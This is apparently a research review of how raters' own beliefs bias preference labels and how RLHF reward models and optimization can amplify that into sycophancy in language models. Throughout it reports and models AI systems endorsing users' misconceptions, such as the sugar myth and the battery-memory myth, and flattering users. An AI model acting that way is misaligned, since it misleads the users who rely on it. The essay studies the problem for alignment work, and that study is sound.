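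Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, found signs of a halo among ordinary Americans. They ran three experiments, with 605, 870 and 824 adults, on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance. About half the participants supported the law and half opposed it. Each read one of two versions of a news-style article about a study of whether the law had improved young adults' access to health care. The versions differed only in the study's results. Participants then rated six statements, including that the article described the study clearly, that the researchers had been careful, and that the study reflected the law's true impact.

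In all three experiments, participants gave higher ratings when the evidence suited their views, by 0.20, 0.52 and 0.47 standard deviations. They don't seem to have made six separate judgments when rating the six statements. Their answers rose and fell together so closely (a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect consistency) that the researchers averaged them into a single score, although some people are more generous raters than others, which would also produce consistent answers.

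Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with selective scrutiny. In the second and third experiments, participants also had to choose the best criticism of the study from three options. The only one that fit the article was that the two age groups being compared differed in ways besides the law's effect on them. About 70% of the participants who had no extra preparation chose it, whether or not they liked the study's result. So people who disliked the result rated the study lower but were no better at spotting its weakness. But the question told everyone to look for a flaw, which may have hidden a difference in how hard they had looked on their own.

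Experiments with longer political arguments also suggest a halo effect. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) asked 152 Americans how far they believed eight political claims, then had them rate a 75-word argument for or against each one. Some arguments offered good evidence, some contradicted themselves halfway through, and others appealed to authority by relying on a public figure's endorsement. On a six-point scale, ratings were about 1.95 points higher when participants' beliefs were most favorable to the argument than when they were least favorable. Good arguments were rated 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority.

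The effect of belief was about the same for good and bad arguments. This suggests that people did not mainly lower their ratings by finding flaws, because the ratings of unwelcome arguments with more flaws should then have dropped more. But this inference depends partly on how the ratings are analyzed. When Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) reduced argument ratings to two categories in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Developers often simplify preference labels in a similar way, so the form of the label could change how large the bias appears.

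*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first, belief had about three times as much effect as argument quality, according to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), a news report on the work. In the second, half of the participants rated the arguments before being asked what they believed, and the results were the same. In the third, the self-contradictory arguments for the left and the right used essentially the same sentences in a different order and ended with opposite conclusions. Each side preferred the version that ended with its own conclusion.

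The finding that belief matters is more secure than the claim that it matters more than quality. That claim rests on comparing the gap between people at opposite ends of the belief scale with the effect of whatever difference in quality the researchers wrote into the arguments. Quality would have mattered more if the bad arguments had been worse.

A third possible explanation is that an argument for something people already believe reminds them of other supporting facts, and they give the argument credit for those facts. If so, they should sometimes falsely remember reading them. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, gave 112 people a surprise memory test after they had rated the arguments. Belief again affected ratings more than quality did (1.2 points against 0.68), but it didn't affect memory in the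 consistent way this explanation requires.

Selective scrutiny and the halo effect can easily occur together, since a fault that someone went looking for can also worsen their overall impression. But the halo effect takes no extra time, so it is probably the bigger risk when a rater has only a minute per comparison.

### When a surprising result should lower the mark

The strongest objection to calling any of this a bias is that a surprising result can be evidence of a bad study. A thermometer that reads 60°C in ice water is probably wrong. Similarly, a rater with good reasons for a belief has grounds to doubt a study that contradicts it.

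Suppose a rater is 90% sure of some claim. A sound study gives the true answer 90% of the time, while a flawed one is no better than a coin toss, and 70% of studies are sound. From this rater's point of view, a sound study has an 82% chance of agreeing with them, because the claim is probably true and the study is probably right about it (0.9 × 0.9), or both of those things fail at once (0.1 × 0.1). A flawed study has a 50% chance of agreeing. Out of 1,000 studies, the rater should expect the following:

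| Result | Sound studies | Flawed studies | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the rater | 574 | 150 | 79% |
| Disagrees with the rater | 126 | 150 | 46% |

The rater began by thinking that any given study had a 70% chance of being sound. After seeing the result, and before reading the method, they should raise that to 79% if the result agrees with their belief or lower it to 46% if it doesn't. The gap depends on how sure they are of that belief. Someone who is only 60% sure should go to 73% or 66%, and someone with no opinion shouldn't adjust at all. A rational discount would therefore produce a larger agreement effect among students with stronger beliefs, which is what Koehler found.

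In the 1993 paper that reported his two experiments, Koehler himself used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to argue that scientists may be justified in thinking less of studies that contradict well-supported beliefs. He also gave reasons against having scientists judge research this way. Edwards and Smith similarly defend selective scrutiny. They argue that searching for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to search mainly where one is likely, such as in arguments for improbable conclusions.

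Wright and Murphy (1984), in *The utility of theories in intuitive statistics*, complained that most studies in this area compared people's judgments with disputed statistical standards. Robert MacCoun, in his 1998 review *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, distinguished a skeptic from a motivated reader. The skeptic reads the evidence fairly but needs more of it before giving up a well-supported belief, while the motivated reader lets the answer they want change how they interpret the evidence. Both might reject the same paper, so a rejection alone can't show which kind of reader a referee is.

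In *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (2014), Ulrike Hahn and Adam Harris argue that "bias" should mean a systematic departure from accuracy, judged against a suitable standard over many cases. By that test, showing that prior beliefs affect ratings isn't enough to show bias, since a rater who ignored good background knowledge would usually be less accurate. This definition seems right to me, but it makes accuracy depend heavily on whether the rater's belief is true.

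Suppose the belief that the rater in the example holds with 90% confidence is false. Sound studies will then usually disagree with the rater. Of the studies that disagree, 81% will be sound, compared with 32% of those that agree. The rater's estimates are 46% and 79%, so the rater will prefer the worse studies despite reasoning correctly.

### Counting the same belief twice

Even when the belief is well founded, the discount is a problem if someone later uses the mark as evidence, because the mark already includes the belief. Taber and Lodge, who have some sympathy for both sides of the argument, note that Bayesian updating requires new evidence to be independent of the prior belief.

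The problem can arise within one person's reasoning. In the example, a study has a 78% chance of giving the true answer before its result is known, averaging over sound and flawed studies. A disagreeing result should therefore lower the rater's confidence in the claim from 90% to 72%. But if the rater first lowers the probability that the study is sound to 46% because of its result, and only then decides how much to learn from that result, their confidence falls only to 81%. The rater has counted their prior belief twice, first in judging the study and then in updating on its result.

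If the rater reads one study on each side, the two should cancel out and the rater should stay at 90%. A rater who makes this mistake with both studies ends up at 95%. Balanced evidence has made them more certain, which is the polarization that Lord and colleagues described.

Pooling makes the error much larger. Suppose three raters share the 90% belief, and each gives the same disagreeing study a 46% chance of being sound. None of them has found a flaw, and all three have reacted to the same result. A disagreeing result is 0.36 times as likely from a sound study as from a flawed one (18% against 50%), so it should multiply the odds of soundness by 0.36 once. An editor who treats the three marks as independent evidence multiplies by 0.36 three times:

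$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 0.36^3 \approx 0.11$$

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 10%, while the same mistake with an agreeing study gives 91%. The shared belief justified a gap of only 79% to 46%.

Adding raters doesn't remove the effect of a belief they share, because averaging cancels only their separate mistakes. The usual way of fitting a reward model treats preference labels as independent observations, so a misconception that ten raters picked up from the same source can count ten times.

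Journals can count a belief again when they choose what to publish. Suppose an editor publishes every study that a rater from the example thinks is more likely sound than flawed. These are all the studies that agree with the rater's belief and none that disagree. A newcomer with no opinion might then read three published studies, treat each as 78% reliable, and become 98% sure of the claim. But under this policy the published studies would agree with each other whether or not the claim was true.

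A Bayesian has good reason to want referees to mark the method without regard to the result. If referees report only what they found in the method, whoever combines the reports can take background knowledge into account once, instead of counting it again with each report.

### What a rational discount doesn't explain

The rational discount is an inference about things a reader can't see, such as whether the researchers followed the procedure they described. It applies much less to faults a reader can see. Mahoney's manuscript described dividing eight children evenly by threes, which is impossible whatever the results, yet referees who read the version with welcome results pointed out the error far less often.

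Edwards and Smith's point about effort is a partial defense, because a referee who expects a paper to be sound may reasonably read it faster. But the referee then has to allow for the difference in effort when comparing papers. Suppose two papers each contain four errors, and a referee catches half the errors in a careful reading and a quarter in a quick one. A referee who reads the unwelcome paper carefully and the welcome one quickly will find two errors in the first and one in the second, and would be wrong to conclude from this that the first is worse.

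Edwards and Smith's own results with short arguments are also hard to explain this way. Everything the students needed was on the screen, and they only had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premise, so a student who thought the conclusion false had no hidden procedure to suspect. In a second experiment, the bias was larger among people with strong feelings about an issue. These people also tended to repeat the same counterargument in different words, which Edwards and Smith note doesn't add a second objection.

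Drummond and Fischhoff's third experiment gives another reason to doubt that the discount is purely rational. Some participants took a short test of scientific reasoning before reading the article and were told to apply the same skills to judging the study's quality. The gap between their ratings of welcome and unwelcome evidence was 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.83 for participants who took the test afterward without those instructions. Taking the test first without the instructions did not significantly reduce the gap. If participants had marked studies down only because a surprising result is a sign of poor quality, asking them to think carefully about quality should not have halved the gap.

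## How a belief gets into a preference label

In the experiments on studies and arguments, researchers usually knew what each participant believed and could compare it with the rating. Preference labels rarely come with a record of what the rater believed. Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot, "Sugar makes my son hyperactive, so I'm cutting it out. Which foods should go first?" Response A lists the foods. Response B explains that controlled trials have not found that sugar affects children's behavior, and suggests looking at the boy's sleep instead. A rater picks A. The developers now have a label favoring the response that goes along with a myth, but raters could have picked that response for quite different reasons.

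### Different reasons for the same label

One rater shares the parent's belief. She has seen children run wild at birthday parties, so to her A looks like sound advice and B like a mistake. This is self-agreement, and she would have picked an answer that blames sugar even if the parent had asked neutrally.

Another rater knows that the sugar story is a myth but picks A anyway, because the parent sounds tired, eating less sugar won't harm the boy, and B reads like a lecture. He is choosing agreement for the parent's sake, and he might do the same for a parent who held the opposite view. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that such a bias can favor opposing stances on the same topic, depending on who is asking. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue therefore wouldn't cancel the bias, and a reward model could still learn to reward agreement.

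Developers sometimes ask for something close to this. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the workers who labeled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had to choose the more helpful response as though the request were their own. A rater who follows that instruction here has to imagine being a parent who blames sugar and wants a list of foods. That parent would probably prefer A, so a rater who picks A has done the job correctly. But a rater could also follow the instruction by imagining a parent who would be glad to learn the truth before getting rid of those foods.

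The remaining possibility is that the rater can't check the claim and goes by what sounds plausible. Suppose a user drains a phone to zero every week to stop the battery from developing a "memory", and asks how long to leave it empty. Response A fluently explains how crystals build up in a battery that never fully discharges, which is roughly true of the nickel-cadmium cells in old cordless phones. Response B says that the lithium-ion battery in a modern phone has practically no memory effect and that draining it completely wears it out faster. A rater who knows nothing about batteries and can't look anything up may well pick A because it sounds more expert. Beliefs still matter here, though less obviously, because what sounds plausible depends on what the rater has heard before. Someone who once owned a cordless phone may half remember the advice in A.

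All four labels record only that the rater preferred the agreeing response in a mixed pair. A search engine might have changed the battery label, and perhaps the label from the rater who believed the sugar myth, if she had thought to check. It would have made no difference to the rater who already knew the facts.

### When the person who asks also judges

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that reward models and language models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses (*author-coupled labeling*) than when somebody else labels them. When a prompt contains a misconception, its writer almost always holds it, whereas an independent rater is no more likely to hold it than raters in general.

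Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters who share a misconception pick the agreeing response in 80% of mixed pairs, and other raters pick it in 30%. Authors who hold the misconception and label their own prompts will then pick the agreeing response 80% of the time. If independent raters label the same pairs instead, and one in five shares the misconception, they will pick it 40% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), so most of the labels will favor the correction.

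The benefit shrinks quickly under other assumptions. If nine in ten raters hold the misconception, independent raters pick the agreeing response 75% of the time, which is hardly better than the authors did. Independent raters also don't help much if those who know better usually side with the user out of kindness. If they do so 70% of the time instead of 30%, independent raters pick the agreeing response 72% of the time, even when only one in five shares the misconception. The conjecture therefore depends on self-agreement being a large part of the bias, as the paper states, and it matters most for misconceptions that most raters don't share.

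The conjecture is untested. The paper's experiments use existing reward models to score machine-written responses, so they can't compare authors with independent raters. There is also a reasonable argument against the conjecture, which is that the parent will spend weeks cooking without sugar and so has a stronger reason than a stranger to want the right answer.

People seem to like being agreed with about their own affairs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Even a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet they trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. This suggests how authors might label answers, but testing the conjecture would also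 require strangers' opinions of the same answers.

### What preferred answers had in common

Early evidence about the labels came from data that developers had already collected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, empathetic or assertive, and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from all the features together and estimate how much each one matters when the others are equal.

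The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to capture nearly everything the larger model had learned to use.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response won, although whether it ranked first depended on the analysis. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, for example. Raters also favored truthful responses, so training on the labels would give a model some incentive both to agree with users and to correct them.

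Part of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for truth. Users are often right, so a response that matches their beliefs is often the more accurate one. The regression controls for truthfulness using GPT-4's judgments, so if GPT-4 missed some errors, the regression would attribute some of the raters' preference for accuracy to agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agreeing with the user always meant saying something false. They collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers then chose between a response that agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive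 because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability the AI model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often as the difficulty rose. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the experiment closely resembles the battery example.

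Sharma and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether independent people can tell a convincing falsehood from the truth, but they did not report asking the crowdworkers what they already believed. A claim that a model trained on human writing rates as likely is probably one that many people accept, so the harder misconceptions may also have been the ones more crowdworkers shared. In that case, the same decline would appear whether crowdworkers favored what they already believed or were unable to check the answers.

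Many people who ask for advice don't state a belief that anyone could check. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied these conversations using the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of *face*, the self-image people want to maintain in front of others. A response can protect a user's face by offering sympathy, hedging instead of giving clear guidance, or accepting the user's framing of the problem.

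The final version of that work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), compared preferred with rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice and in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o marked each response for emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. In the advice data, 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones offered emotional validation, while 58% and 54% were indirect. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for indirectness. Preferred responses were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing in either dataset.

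Accepting the user's framing comes closest to endorsing a belief, as when Response A lists foods without questioning whether sugar is the problem. Raters in these datasets apparently liked a gentler manner but didn't favor responses that left the user's premise alone. That pattern fits kindness toward the user better than self-agreement. However, the marks don't distinguish undeserved sympathy from the sympathy that, for example, a grieving user should get.

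### Whether the user deserved agreement

A count of responses that agree with the user can't by itself reveal a bias, because agreeing is correct when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore had an AI grader judge each user's claims before judging the responses. The grader labeled a claim valid if the evidence supported it, invalid if the evidence refuted it, and contested if experts really disagree. Other labels covered cases such as unsupported claims and personal experiences that nobody else can verify. The grader then scored each response from 0, for strongly challenging the claim, to 6, for explicitly endorsing it.

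They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers labeled responses in the role of the user. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter prompts and vote between two models' responses. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers compared the chosen response with each of the other three. For each dataset, they calculated an agreement margin, the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The grader processed 41,783 interactions in all.

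| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
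| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in every dataset, ranging from 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreement was +14.5 for valid factual claims, compared with +3.4 for invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. They add that even agreement with valid claims could cause problems later, because a model trained on many such examples might learn to associate agreement itself with reward.

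Chatbot Arena fits this reassuring picture less well. Its voters strongly favored the more agreeable response on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by +23.4, their largest margin in the table. The moral category covers requests like one of the researchers' examples, in which a tenant wants to ruin a negligent landlord's ratings by posting reviews from several accounts. Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly toward the less agreeable response on invalid claims in this category.

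This contrast is less certain than the overall margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on only slightly more than 100 would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. With that much uncertainty, Chatbot Arena's +23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but Community Alignment's −2.3 could easily be due to chance.

The datasets differ in too many other ways for the contrast to support the author-coupling conjecture, although it is consistent with the fact that Chatbot Arena's voters normally judge answers to their own prompts. The two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, so a model that wrote better answers and was also more agreeable would raise the margin even if voters cared only about quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task itself matters, since Chatbot Arena's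 voters may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. That is plausible, but they did not vary the instructions to test it.

The bias is smaller on a stricter measure, for which the grader flagged responses that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In 10.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the preferred response had this fault, and in 8.8% only the rejected one did, a gap of about 2 points. The gap was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters disliked the opposite fault, challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, preferred responses were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to do this, so voters there seem to have avoided unfair corrections more than they sought unearned agreement.

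The margin in favor of the more agreeable response also varied with users' tone. When a user was right but seemed defensive or unwilling to hear criticism, it was +21.8 in Chatbot Arena and +19.3 in HH-RLHF. When a user was right and had invited criticism, it fell to +13.4 and +13.9. Chatbot Arena users who were wrong but had invited criticism leaned slightly toward the less agreeable response (−3.5). That lean is small enough to be chance, but it is what one would expect if some users want to hear that they are mistaken.

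The consequences of being wrong had no consistent effect on the margin. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A dataset's average margin therefore depends partly on which conversations it contains. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims and more defensive users than HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and how users see themselves.

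The problem also appears in parts of Community Alignment. Among its American annotators, the margin in favor of agreement was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and only +3.4 for valid ones, the reverse of what one would want. The +10.1 figure comes from 375 comparisons that represent only about 125 actual choices, so it may not hold up. The same annotators leaned against agreement when users made contested claims about themselves (−14.2).

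These results all depend on the AI grader, which both decided whether the user was right and scored the responses. When deciding whether a response had agreed inappropriately, it matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items. Deciding which of two responses was more agreeable proved harder, and two other AI graders matched the main one in only 54% and 61% of pairs. Random errors of this kind usually pull a margin toward zero, so the real preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger than the table shows. The overall result pointed the same way with all three graders in all three datasets.

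### How a small margin can hide a strong bias

Sharma, Cheng, Bhattacharjee and their colleagues all measured agreement with the user. Their datasets don't show whether the rater agreed with the user too, and without that information a margin near zero isn't very reassuring. Let $s$ be the share of raters who hold the user's view, and let $q$ be the probability that a rater picks the response that matches the rater's own view. Suppose that every pair is a mixed pair, that there are no ties, and that a rater who rejects the user's view agrees with the correction. The agreeing response then wins with probability $sq + (1-s)(1-q)$. Subtracting the probability that it loses gives:

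$$\text{agreement margin} = (2s - 1)(2q - 1)$$

If raters pick the response that matches their own view 80% of the time and half of them share the user's view, the margin in favor of responses that agree with the user is zero. Self-agreement strongly influences the labels, but the two groups of raters cancel each other out. If 60% share the user's view, the margin is (0.6 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points, which is close to the overall figure for HH-RLHF. A mild preference for pleasing the user would also produce a 12-point margin.

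The cancellation mostly disappears when the rater is also the user, because $s$ is then close to 1. With the same 80% self-agreement, the margin would be 60 points. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won only 59% of untied pairs, a margin of 18 points, so self-agreement is unlikely to be that strong there in general. This argument is limited because many responses that the grader scored as more agreeable were probably just warmer, and some users enter claims they don't believe to see how a model will react.

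Even if preference labels are clearly biased, that bias may not be the main source of sycophancy in finished models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three openly documented models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

### Raters who stated their own views

Most of the evidence linking raters' beliefs to their labels comes from related tasks. For *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch news dataset, annotators judged how partisan articles were and reported their own politics. Nearly half placed themselves on the left and about 20% on the right. The researchers suspected that annotators' politics would bias the ratings, and found that an "extreme-right" group used the partisan labels less than others did. Those annotators may have overlooked a slant they agreed with, or may just have used the scale differently.

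*Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) likewise recorded annotators' political affiliation and used a statistical model to estimate how annotators' characteristics influenced their labels. In both projects, however, annotators were describing a text, for example by labeling an article partisan, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

The most direct evidence is from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), in which Stray, Yang and colleagues asked people for their position on an issue and then had them rate an AI response about it. The study had 7,434 American participants and covered 20 issues on which public opinion is closely divided, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The prompts came from Reddit posts and ranged from neutral questions to strongly partisan ones. For each prompt, the researchers collected the default responses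 of five leading models. They also had GPT-5.4 write a response arguing for each side and a balanced response with a short paragraph for each. Participants rated one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it.

On average, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than people on the conservative side did. Grok's defaults did not lean liberal overall. The two sides' approval of the balanced responses differed by less than 5% on average, which suggests that participants were reacting to what the responses said about the issue. If conservatives had trusted AI less in general, they should have rated the balanced responses lower too.

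Participants approved of balanced responses only slightly less than one-sided responses that agreed with them, with a difference of less than 10% on average. Across all 20 issues, the researchers found responses that people on both sides approved of at high rates, so people with strong views still seem able to recognize a good answer that doesn't share those views.

Participants also rated each response for bias, fairness, how well it summarized the issue and whether it included their own view. These ratings correlated so strongly with approval that the researchers treated them as measures of the same underlying attitude. This resembles the halo effect among Mahoney's referees, and it suggests that raters asked whether a response is fair may not judge that independently of whether they like it.

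The study doesn't directly test preference labels. Participants gave approval ratings to single responses, and the researchers chose questions about values, such as whether to support a carbon tax, instead of questions with a correct answer. The results therefore can't show how often a false belief leads a rater to reject a true response. But the design does separate the rater's position from the user's, whereas most datasets combine the two. Participants had not written the prompts, so a supporter of gun control might be rating an answer to a user who opposed it. The data are public, so someone could use them to compare how much each position affects ratings.

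Existing preference datasets are less suitable for this. Stray and colleagues considered PRISM, a dataset designed to capture how preferences differ between people, but it doesn't include participants' positions on the issues. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so its labels are author-coupled. (Cheng and colleagues took 946 of the 1,404 advice queries in the 2025 version of their study from PRISM, so most of those labels came from people judging answers to their own questions.) Community Alignment contains no political prompts.

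The small difference in approval between balanced and one-sided responses could also become much larger in pairwise labels. Suppose nearly everyone on one side of an issue likes the balanced answer but slightly prefers the one that takes their side. They would give the two answers similar approval ratings, but if they had to choose between them, they would almost always choose the one-sided answer.

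## From biased labels to a biased model

A bias in preference labels can affect what a trained model tells its users only if it remains after developers combine several raters' judgments, fit a reward model and train the language model. The last step can enlarge the bias.

### Why more raters don't remove a shared lean

If three raters who share a belief label the same pair independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the response that confirms the belief, a majority vote favors that response 64.8% of the time (all three pick it in 21.6% of cases, and exactly two in 43.2%). The figure rises to 68.3% with five raters and about 98% with 101.

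Majority voting exaggerates whatever tendency the raters already have. This helps if each rater is right 60% of the time, but hurts if each favors a false claim 60% of the time. Averaging the raters' scores would preserve the tendency without exaggerating it.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this lean from correlation between raters. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters whose probability of preferring a given response has shifted by $\delta$, the overall probability shifts by $f\delta$. A 15-point shift in 20% of the labels therefore moves the overall probability by 3 points, even if every rater works independently.

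Correlation means that raters who work under the same conditions tend to err in the same direction at the same time. It leaves the average shift unchanged but reduces how much information each extra rater adds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The standard correction divides the number of raters by $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who overlooked this would calculate the standard error of a 50% preference as 1.6 percentage points instead of about 7. A 3-point lean would still be in the labels, but it would be too small to distinguish from noise.

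The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation, but this hypothesis is also untested. The algebra doesn't depend on stress, however, and also applies to a misconception that many raters share. Checking whether raters agree won't expose such a misconception, because the raters who hold it will agree with each other.

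### From a lean to a reward gap

Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia analyze the next two steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For each mixed pair on a prompt in which the user believes something false, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response. A 50% chance gives log-odds of 0, a 60% chance gives $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, and a 40% chance gives −0.405. Their mixed-pair statistic, $B$, is the average over all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model writes each response:

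$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correcting response wins})}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two scores. If the reward model reproduces the raters' probabilities exactly, the score difference in each mixed pair equals that pair's log-odds. The average of these differences over all mixed pairs is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of corrections. This reward gap therefore equals $B$.

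Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can differ in direction from the overall win rate. Suppose the agreeing response to a prompt wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it endorses something absurd. Agreement wins 54% of the time overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score. An agreement margin counts wins, so it can't determine the sign of the reward gap.

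Real reward models don't fit raters' preferences exactly. The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent some patterns of preference, such as A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $B$ is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They also prove that a large enough $B$ guarantees a positive gap. If every probability lies between 10% and 90%, an average error of 3 percentage points on mixed pairs can reduce the gap by at most 0.33, so a $B$ of 0.405 would still leave a positive gap, but an average error of 4 points could eliminate it.

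The theorem describes what follows if raters lean toward agreement on a given prompt. It doesn't establish that they do, or why they would.

### How optimization enlarges the gap

If reinforcement learning worked perfectly, the probability of each response would end up proportional to its starting probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score. The optimization strength, $\beta$, is high when developers penalize the model only weakly for moving away from its starting version. Shapira and colleagues use this to calculate exactly how much the rate of agreement changes:

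$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ e^{\beta r})}{\text{average of } e^{\beta r}}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's responses. If agreeing responses tend to have larger weights, $e^{\beta r}$, than corrections, the covariance is positive and training makes the model agree more often. If corrections tend to have the larger weights, training makes the model agree less often.

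In the simplest case, raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair. Every agreeing response then scores 0.405 more than every correction. At strength 1, the weight of an agreeing response is $e^{0.405} = 1.5$ times that of a correction. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time ends up agreeing $0.3 \times 1.5 / (0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7)$ of the time, or about 39%. At strength 5, the ratio is $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and the model ends up agreeing about 76% of the time.

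| Raters prefer agreement | Model agrees before training | After, at strength 1 | After, at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 53% | 30% | 33% | 44% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 7% |

A model that starts at 50% and trains at strength 1 ends up agreeing as often as the raters prefer agreement. At higher strengths, it agrees more often than the raters prefer it. The third row uses the 3-point shift from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example. This shift adds only 0.12 to the reward gap, but at strength 5 it moves the model from 30% to 44% agreement. In the last row, the starting model almost never endorses the error, so training has few agreeing responses to make more likely.

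The average gap is an unreliable guide under strong optimization because the exponential gives far more weight to the few highest-scoring responses. If every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in 20 scores 3 and the rest score 0, agreement has the higher average. A model that initially agrees 30% of the time would agree 37% of the time at strength 1, but only about 2% at strength 3, because the rare high-scoring corrections would receive most of the weight. Conversely, a few very persuasive agreeing responses could make a model sycophantic even if raters usually preferred corrections.

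### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a sycophancy test by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

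The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, which fits the finding that raters usually, but not always, prefer them.

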